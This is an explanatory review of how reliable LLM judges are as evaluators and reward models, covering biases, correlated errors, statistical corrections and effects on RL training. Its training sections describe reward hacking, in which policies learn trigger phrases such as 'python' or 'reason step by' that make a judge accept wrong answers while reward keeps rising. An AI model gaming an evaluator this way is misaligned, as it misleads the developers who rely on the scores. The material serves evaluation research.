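Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality and reward extra length that adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues' padding test covers only models from 2023. The preference for length also varies between model families, so developers need to repeat the test on the judge they plan to use.

Tidy formatting and fluent wording can similarly lead a judge to give an answer a higher mark for factual accuracy. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance calls this a halo effect and recommends giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate evaluator. Evaluators can be tested for this effect by rewording an answer without changing its content and checking whether the score changes.

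Tiwari and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a process reward model, which scores a solution's reasoning step by step. They trained a policy against it and then rephrased the policy's solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that share of the apparent improvement had come from how the policy worded its reasoning. Rule-based checkers are also sensitive to form. In Xin's audit, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

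Judges can also give too much weight to something relevant. Each proposal in TASTE responded to a question about AI safety, and the instructions told both human and model judges not to focus on how well it answered that question. When two proposals responded to the same question, the models' written reasons still relied mainly on how well each answered it in 42% of cases. Baig and colleagues then removed the question from view, and accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct verdicts, but it suggests that hiding a distraction can work better than telling a model to ignore it.

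### Preference for a model's own output

A model may favour its own output for at least two reasons. The style is familiar, and the model may make the same mistakes when judging an answer as when writing it. If it has learned a false claim, it can include that claim in an answer and later mark it as correct.

To measure a model's bias toward its own answers, researchers need an independent measure of quality, because a strong model's answers may actually be better. They also need models to judge one another's work, since a model that rates its own answers above human ones may prefer AI writing in general.

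*What Proves You Wrong* hides the author's name, which stops a judge from favouring a famous model, but the judge can still recognise a model's style. TASTE avoids this problem by having Claude Opus 4.6 write every proposal, so no judge can prefer its own work to another model's. As a result, TASTE cannot show how a judge would treat proposals from people or from other models.

Judges give higher scores to models from their own family, which Google's guidance lists as a known problem. Using a judge from another company helps if the bias is limited to related models, but models from different companies also share many errors, so a fully independent judge is hard to find.

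### One rule at a time or all at once

Checking each criterion separately, as Google advises, can change the verdicts a model reaches compared with checking many at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton University in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using six judges and 500 conversations between people and AI systems. They simplified 57 rules from OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Each judge checked every conversation against one rule at a time and then against the full set.

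In two cases on the project page by Liao and colleagues, an automated judge found that a reply broke a rule when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57 rules. In the first, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI system called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, when given only that rule, but found no violations when given the full set. In the second, someone who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the AI system urged them to do it. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given that rule alone, but described the same reply as encouraging safe behaviour when given the full set.

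The study counts a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on the full set of rules differs from what its verdicts on the individual rules imply. For example, a judge that finds one rule broken should also say that the reply violates the set. The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

Part of this increase could come from false alarms adding up across checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. The judge's verdict on the full set could be right in many of those conversations.

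False alarms are only part of the explanation. Liao and colleagues also had the judges record a verdict on every rule while looking at the full set. The overall verdict almost always matched this list, so the judges were combining their verdicts correctly. But they applied individual rules differently. For each judge, the change was statistically significant for between 65% and 79% of the rules, and nearly all of these changes were towards leniency.

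More leniency isn't always wrong. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and similarly, a style rule such as "be concise and conversational" should sometimes give way to a more important rule. Many of the largest changes were on style rules like this. However, all six judges also became more lenient about a rule against a system pursuing goals other than those it was given, which was meant as a firm limit. The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it cannot show how often the lenient verdict was wrong.

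Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Instructions.** They required the judge to go through every rule before deciding. This made three of the models more consistent, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B became less so.
- **Training.** They used GRPO to reward one judge, Gemma-4-31B, when its verdict on the full set matched its earlier separate verdicts. Its inconsistency rate on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. The judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so it had not simply lowered its standards for each rule.
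- **Rewriting the rules.** Gemma-4-31B revised the rules, looked for cases that the revised version left unclear, and also served as the judge. The two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent where they had not been before, and made 4.0% inconsistent.

Both successful rewrites added rules about which other rules take priority and when exceptions apply, so the order of priority is no longer left to the judge. Because these additions also change what the rules mean, the researchers advise checking every revision. The training remedy treats the separate verdicts as correct, but the researchers say that training them to match the verdicts on the full set would be equally valid.

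A developer could avoid the inconsistency by checking each rule separately, but that takes 57 calls to the judge instead of one and ignores legitimate connections between rules. Constitutional AI, for instance, applied one principle at a time. If a developer trains a policy on single-rule verdicts and then tests it against the whole list, the policy could appear to have improved more than it did, because the judge is more lenient when given the whole list.

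### Why nine judges count as two

Google also recommends running at least two different models on the same output, in the hope that they make different mistakes and outvote each other's errors. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 90% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If all nine made the same mistakes, the vote would still be right only 70% of the time.

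Kohli estimates where real judges fall between these extremes with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information. On the MNLI questions, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges counted as $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2 votes. At this correlation, no number of judges would count as more than about 2.6 votes.

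| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the majority vote, at 72.0%, did better than picking one judge at random would. It was still far below the 94% that independent judges would have reached.

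Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9. The stronger judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. Asking the judges to reason before answering also made their errors more alike.

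Hard questions alone do not explain the shared errors. The predictions in the table already account for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. On the MNLI questions that at least 80% of people answered the same way, nine judges still provided only about 2.7 effective votes. Assuming that the people who labelled the questions were interchangeable, Kohli estimates that a human panel would provide about four to six effective votes on the inference questions, roughly twice as many as the models.

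More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered little of the loss. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight and using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates without correct labels. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method that also accounted for correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. However, Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues beat majority voting on most benchmarks with another method that models shared errors.

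All of Kohli's tests had a fixed set of possible answers, so the correlation may differ when judges score essays or long reports. Still, the results give reason to doubt that agreement between models proves a verdict right. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9% of them, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Disagreement was more informative, because the majority was right only 63% of the time when at least one judge dissented. A split vote is therefore a reasonable sign that a person should look at the output.

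## Can benchmark scores be trusted when the judge is imperfect?

Raw scores from an imperfect judge can be wrong by tens of percentage points, and they can rank the worse of two systems higher. A small human-labelled sample can correct much of the error. But if the judge is no more accurate than the system it scores, the judge can replace at most about half of the human labels.

### From the true pass rate to the observed one

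Suppose a share $p$ of a system's outputs is good. If TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and FPR is its false positive rate, the system's score is

$$\text{observed} = \text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1 - p)$$

Because J is TPR minus FPR, the right-hand side equals $\text{FPR} + J \times p$. Solving for $p$ gives the true pass rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

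Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Its example is a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. A system that is right 40% of the time scores 54%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The judge overrates the weak system and underrates the strong one, so a true gap of 55 points shrinks to 33 in the scores. Only a system that is right exactly 75% of the time gets an accurate score.

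### When the ranking survives

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by J. The better system still comes first, though a small lead becomes harder to tell from chance. Unequal error rates can reverse the order, for example if one system's mistakes are more convincing:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are good | 60% | 45% |
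| Good outputs accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Bad outputs accepted | 20% | 40% |
| Observed score | 62% | 62.5% |

System B scores higher although it is actually 15 points worse. If the judge had accepted only 20% of B's bad outputs, B would have scored 51.5%. Judging more outputs would only make B's false lead look more certain.

The correction recovers a system's true score if it uses the judge's error rates on that system. For B, this gives $(0.625 - 0.40)/0.50$, or 45%. A developer who measured the judge's errors only on A and applied them to B would get 60.7% for B and still rank it first.

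Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. Gemma was right on 76.6% of questions and Qwen on 71.8%, but the judge scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. The reversal came mostly from false negatives, because the judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right answer by poor reasoning.

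Fiedler then corrected both scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen, and Qwen's false lead grew from 12.7 points to 33. The correction divides the observed gap by J. This undoes the shrinkage when the judge has the same error rates on both models, but magnifies a false gap when the rates differ.

On law questions, the same judge scored Gemma at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, although their actual accuracies were only 33.4% and 30.8%. The judge's 2.5-point gap between the models was close to the actual 2.6 points only because it happened to overrate both by about 39 points.

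A judge that is weaker than every system it ranks can reverse the whole ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions when every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and scores each system by how often it agrees with the judge. One system gets those 80 right and 5 more, and another gets the 80 right and 15 more. The better system disagrees with the judge on 15 questions and scores 85%, while the worse one disagrees on 5 and scores 95%.

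When Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly, judged ten leading models, it mixed up their order without fully reversing it. Dorner and colleagues also calculate the worst case for a judge that agrees with the true verdicts 85% of the time on every system. Such a judge is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart, and leading models often differ by one or two.

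### Correcting a large judged sample with a small human one

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that doesn't require the judge's error rates. People label a small random sample, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set. The difference between the human labels and the judge's scores on the sample determines how much to adjust the larger set's score.

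Suppose the judge has scored 10,000 outputs from system A and accepted 62%. People label another 200, picked at random, and call 59% of them good, while the judge accepts 61% of the same 200. The judge was 2 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected score is 60%. In general,

$$\hat{p} = h + \lambda \, (a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

where $h$ is the share that people call good in the sample, $a_{\text{sample}}$ is the share the judge accepts in the sample, and $a_{\text{all}}$ is the share it accepts in the large set. The example uses a weight $\lambda$ of 1. A weight of 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. A bad judge therefore costs precision, and a well-chosen weight limits that cost by relying on the judge less.

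The two corrections can differ considerably in precision. The table applies the standard formula for each to systems A and B, with 200 randomly chosen human labels per system and enough judged outputs that only the human labels limit precision. The margins of error are at 95% confidence.

| Method | A (truly 60%) | B (truly 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.9 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±6.8 points | ±11.5 points |
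| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±4.8 points | ±5.9 points |

For A, correcting by error rates does no better than ignoring the judge, and for B it does much worse. The correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and discards what they show directly about the system's quality. It also divides by J, so a poor judge magnifies any uncertainty in the error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which the prediction-powered approach is strictly more precise.

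Prediction-powered inference generally needs a labelled sample from every system being scored. The older correction lets a developer measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them on a new system without new labels. That works only if the error rates stay the same, and checking this takes labels for the new system.

Prediction-powered inference also does not fully correct for a very poor judge. On the biology questions, where the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The 95% interval, 5.9 to 23.7, did not contain the true value.

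### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With $n$ human labels out of $N$ outputs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from

$$n' = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2 (1 - n/N)}$$

human labels without a judge. If people label 50 of 1,000 outputs and $\rho^2$ is 0.4, those labels are worth about 81. However many more outputs the judge scores, they can never be worth more than 83.

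Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 whenever the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. The judge can then at best double the value of each human label, which means that it saves at most half of them. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- People and the judge both give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- People label outputs chosen uniformly at random.
- The method must be right on average whatever the judge's biases, and it uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
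- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge agrees with people on 90% of its answers. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones. Combining its verdicts with human labels is then as informative as having 1.8 times as many human labels. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, it still agrees with people 90% of the time, but the multiple falls to 1.25. The gain is limited because, when a system rarely fails, even a fairly accurate judge makes about as many errors as the system does, so its verdicts reveal little about the failures.

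The assumption about accuracy does not always hold. Checking an answer may be much easier for the judge than producing one, or a developer may use a strong model to evaluate a cheap, weak one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. When answers are compared in pairs, a system may win only 60% of the time while the judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, in which case the theorem's limit of two does not apply.

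In practice, the gains were still small. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU, and GPT-4 on MT-Bench. They found that pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the value of a label only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little, but the gain stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

Halving the number of labels saves a lot of time when each one takes an expert an hour, but evaluating the best models will still require people. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ranking models, since even a highly accurate judge cannot perfectly reproduce people's preferences.

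### What to report

Most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Researchers often justify using raw scores by showing that the judge agrees well with people on a small sample. Arawjo (2026) tested this defence in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* by simulating comparisons with no real difference. A sound statistical test should report a difference in only 5% of such cases. With a biased judge giving pass-or-fail scores, the tests reported one about 37% of the time, even when the judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.81.

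On rating scales, higher agreement could increase the risk of a false finding. For most measures, the risk peaked at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error to mask its bias, so a small bias looks like a clear result.

Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores however good the agreement looks, and gives some rules of thumb:

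- Collect at least 30 human labels per system, on outputs chosen at random.
- Keep these labels separate from any used to improve the judge's instructions. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate than it is.
- Aim for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, at which each label is worth roughly 1.5.
- If $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, discard the judge's scores and use the human labels alone, or improve the judge and test it on fresh data.

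A study can randomly sample outputs for human labelling at different rates for different kinds of output. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a study can use fewer labels by assigning a larger share of them to the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly.

Fiedler adds that reports should give the judge's error rates and J separately for each system, with their uncertainty. If J is low or differs between systems, researchers should make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

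Reports also need to name the judge's exact version. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. After a vendor upgraded one of its judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the judge, not the product, had changed.

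### When failures are rare

A judge with a high J can still raise mostly false alarms if almost every output is good. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and a judge flags every bad output but also flags 1% of the good ones. Its J is 0.99. Among 10,000 outputs, it will flag 10 bad ones and about 100 good ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 9%.

MagicSchool uses 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in distress or praising poor work. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. Precision was this low even though the judges wrongly flagged good outputs only about 8% of the time. After Rohlfs and colleagues revised the judges, the new versions raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real, a precision of 48.9%.

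The team made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** For most judges, the same model examined a case three to five times, and the system raised a flag only if every run failed it. It stopped at the first pass, so most cases cost little more than a single run.
- **A model for each task.** The team picked the model that worked best for each kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled many judgments about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 handled much of the checking of structure and mathematics.
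- **Less sensitive rubrics.** Depending on the judge, the new instructions required a failure to be unambiguous, required it to dominate the response, or told the model to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it on any one item.

Under the old rubric for flattery, for example, a response could fail for three phrases of strong praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's work. Under the new one, a response fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise visibly displaces the teaching.

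Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. Five judges still use a single run, yet one of them, the reading-level judge, went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none. Moving from one run to three cut flags by only about 40% for three of the safety and accuracy judges. If the false alarms had been random, three runs would have removed nearly all of them, so the model must have been repeating many of the same mistakes.

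A judge can raise fewer flags by missing real failures. To check for this, the team wrote 570 cases with severe, obvious failures, and the revised judges caught all of them. This test did not measure how many milder failures the judges now miss. Part of the improvement comes from a narrower definition of failure, since some responses that the old rubrics would have failed now pass by design.

The precision figures are approximate because the team tuned and measured the judges on the same 2,482 cases, and checked the old flags partly with automatic rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable for deciding which outputs analysts should read, but not for live moderation, where a missed failure reaches a student.

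## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A more accurate judge trains a better model only up to a point. Very inaccurate judges usually train poor models, but among reasonably good judges, a difference of a few points in accuracy only weakly predicts which will train the best model. It matters more whether the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and whether the judge's scores distinguish between the outputs that the policy actually writes.

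### Random errors slow learning

If a judge's errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether an output is good, J scales the learning signal. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, the share of bad outputs keeps shrinking as long as J is above 0. At a J of 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps to reach the same point as it would with a perfect judge. At 0, the policy drifts without improving, and below 0 it gets steadily worse.

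GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of outputs that the judge accepts. On a hard problem, where only 10% of outputs are good, two judges with the same J can give very different signals:

| Judge | J | Outputs accepted | J/σ |
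|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 10% | 3.33 |
| Rejects 40% of good outputs | 0.6 | 6% | 2.53 |
| Accepts 40% of bad outputs | 0.6 | 46% | 1.20 |

False positives do more damage than false negatives in GRPO because they make the rewards vary for reasons unrelated to quality. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this extra variation scales every reward down. The difference is smaller in practice because false negatives can leave a group with no accepted outputs. A judge that accepts 6% of outputs will reject all 16 outputs in a group 37% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a correction for developers who know their judge's error rates. The correction is exact for a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and approximate for GRPO itself.

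Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems and deliberately reversing some of the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
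| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In theory, every judge with a J above 0 leads to the same final accuracy given enough training. These runs were too short to test that, and real training budgets are also limited, so slower learning usually means a worse model. Rad and colleagues also switched off GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. With the penalty on, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A noisier judge provides a weaker reward signal, so the policy settles closer to where it started, and more training steps do not help.

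### An accurate judge that misleads

Real judges' errors are often not random. Suppose a policy's outputs start out 50% correct, 49% wrong in ordinary ways and 1% tricks, such as wrong answers containing a phrase that always makes the judge accept them. The judge accepts 90% of correct outputs, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and every trick. It is right about 89% of the time, and its J is 0.78. But a trick always earns a reward of 1, while a correct output averages 0.90 and an ordinary wrong one 0.10, so the policy would earn the most reward by using a trick every time.

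A second judge makes random errors on 25% of outputs, so its J is 0.50. Correct outputs still receive the highest average reward, 0.75, compared with 0.25 for every kind of wrong output, including tricks.

To see where each judge leads, suppose that every round of training keeps only the accepted outputs, and that the policy's next outputs contain each kind in the same proportions:

| Round | Correct, 89% accurate judge | Tricks, 89% accurate judge | Correct, 75% accurate judge |
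|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 2% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 96% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 37 | 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 8% | 92% | over 99.9% |

For the first three rounds, the more accurate judge seems to train a better policy. After that, the policy gets worse while its average reward keeps rising, from 0.51 at the start to 0.99 at round 60. The judge does not change, but its accuracy falls to 45% by round 37 because by then the policy produces mostly outputs that the judge scores incorrectly.

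With GRPO, a group of 16 outputs would not include the trick 85% of the time, so the trick might take much longer to spread, or might disappear first.

### Planting errors in a perfect judge

Gupta and Joshi sort errors by whether the policy can exploit them. A systematic error follows some property of the question or the output, such as its format, while a random error does not. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. Across the studies in their survey, random errors mostly delayed learning, while exploitable ones made it stall or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy could not trigger reduced accuracy somewhat or did little harm.

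The arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* show the contrast most clearly, because the researchers added one kind of error at a time to a perfect judge. They trained Qwen3 1.7B (20.6% accuracy at the start) and OLMo 3 7B (16.2%) for up to 500 steps.

| Error added to the judge | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
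| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words had very different effects because of the text that accompanied them. Outputs that began with "Certainly" usually went on to reason normally, so the policy kept some of its skill and stopped improving once nearly every output earned full marks. Outputs with "python" contained imitation code instead of the actual calculation.

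The researchers measure this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect judge. It is negative if those outputs are worse than average. They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
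|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A trigger is most dangerous when it is common and occurs with bad outputs. With the trigger "reason step by", for example, the policy learned to repeat its instructions over and over instead of answering. A rare trigger that occurs with bad outputs tends to disappear, because correct answers become common before the policy can learn to exploit it.

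Removing some of a judge's errors can make it do more harm. When the researchers halved the range of near misses that the judge accepted, by allowing only those above the correct answer or only those below it, the judge made fewer mistakes at the start of training. But the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because its errors now pushed every answer in one direction.

Exploitation also depends on how reliably a trick works and on which policy is being trained. When "python" worked only half the time, the policies did not exploit it, as the worked example would suggest, because a correct answer then earned more reward on average. Another small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, never wrote "python" and trained as if the judge were perfect. The policies coped even when the judge rejected every correct answer in English, and Qwen3 did so by learning to answer in Chinese.

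These experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem and errors that the researchers designed. Real judges have many flaws at once, and nobody knows in advance which ones training will teach a policy to exploit.

### Why some studies call noisy rewards harmless and others destructive

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. The average score was 89.0 with correct results, stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% reversed, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, so the true loss at 20% could be close to 3 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

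In those runs, each error reversed every result in a group of outputs, so GRPO computed advantages of the right size but the wrong sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, or 60% of it when $p$ is 20%. Reversing results for individual outputs seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 86.3, compared with 88.3 when whole groups were reversed, though the 86.3 comes from only two runs.

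Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how errors in the answer key affect training. Earlier researchers had replaced the correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong ones that the model itself had produced. At least 16% of these "wrong" answers were right, which had made training on them look more successful than it was. Zhu and Kang removed those and trained the model only on the remaining wrong answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% of the answers wrong, it scored an average of 1.5 points lower across five benchmarks than with correct answers.

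Gupta and Joshi point out that the two papers studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a mistake that earned a reward once would usually earn nothing the next time. A wrong answer key repeats the same error every time, and in Zhu and Kang's data it also matched a mistake the model already tended to make. J is negative on such a problem because the judge accepts a bad answer and rejects the good ones, but averaging J over all problems can hide this.

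Even so, "destructive" is a strong word for the result. Nothing collapsed as it did with "python", probably because thousands of unrelated wrong answers share no trick that would earn a reward on every question. In a second experiment, Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions from a widely used training set and found errors in 62% of the answers. Training on the corrected answers gave 5% to 12% higher accuracy across five models.

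Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that fits none of these explanations. Completely random rewards, with a J of 0, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math 7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test during its original training, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first part of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, which matters for the whole field because 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang also used Qwen2.5-Math 7B, but they found similar losses on problem sets that included competitions newer than the model.

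### Cheap judges can train good models

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a later study by Plesner and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on open-ended tasks. They screened 52 models as judges, selected 12 and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were medical questions from HealthBench and legal and financial questions from PRBench, all with rubrics written by experts. They measured the training judges' accuracy against the verdicts of three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which also scored the trained models.

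These are the results for seven of the judges on the hard HealthBench questions, with policy scores in points out of 100:

| Training judge | Accuracy | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81% | 28 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 32 | not completed |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 3 |
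| No training | | 16 | 8 |

Gemma 4 26B trained the 8B policy as well as Gemma 4 31B did, despite being 6 points less accurate. Qwen3 Next 80B trained it at least as well as GPT-OSS 20B did, despite being 16 points less accurate. A judge's accuracy still correlates with the 8B policy's score at 0.86 across the eleven judges other than Qwen3 8B, though much of that correlation comes from the very weak LFM2. Including Qwen3 8B lowers it to 0.35.

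Qwen3 8B is the most worrying case because it was nearly as accurate as Grok 4.20, yet every policy trained with it ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause. The 4B and 1.7B policies failed as well, so a model grading its own work does not fully explain the problem. The failure with LFM2 was easier to see because the smallest policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens (word fragments) to about one.

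Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-OSS 20B. At those prices, grading the 96,000 or so answers in a training run would cost about $12,800, $43 and $8, respectively. Most of the difference comes from the price per token, not the number of calls to the judge.

Plesner and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a judge for the 8B policy. Using Gemma 4 26B in every test left the policy an average of 1 point below the result with the best judge for each test, and gave 95% of the available improvement. Using the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy left it 2.7 points below and gave 82%. On the mixed set of easier and harder HealthBench questions, the second method left it 6.2 points below and gave less than half the improvement. The comparison unfairly favors Gemma 4 26B, because the researchers picked it after seeing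 the results.

The study shows that a good judge need not be expensive, but not that accuracy is unimportant, since the cheap Gemma 4 31B was also the most accurate of the twelve judges. The choice of judge can still matter. On the mixed HealthBench questions, only three of the eleven judges that completed training with the 1.7B policy improved it.

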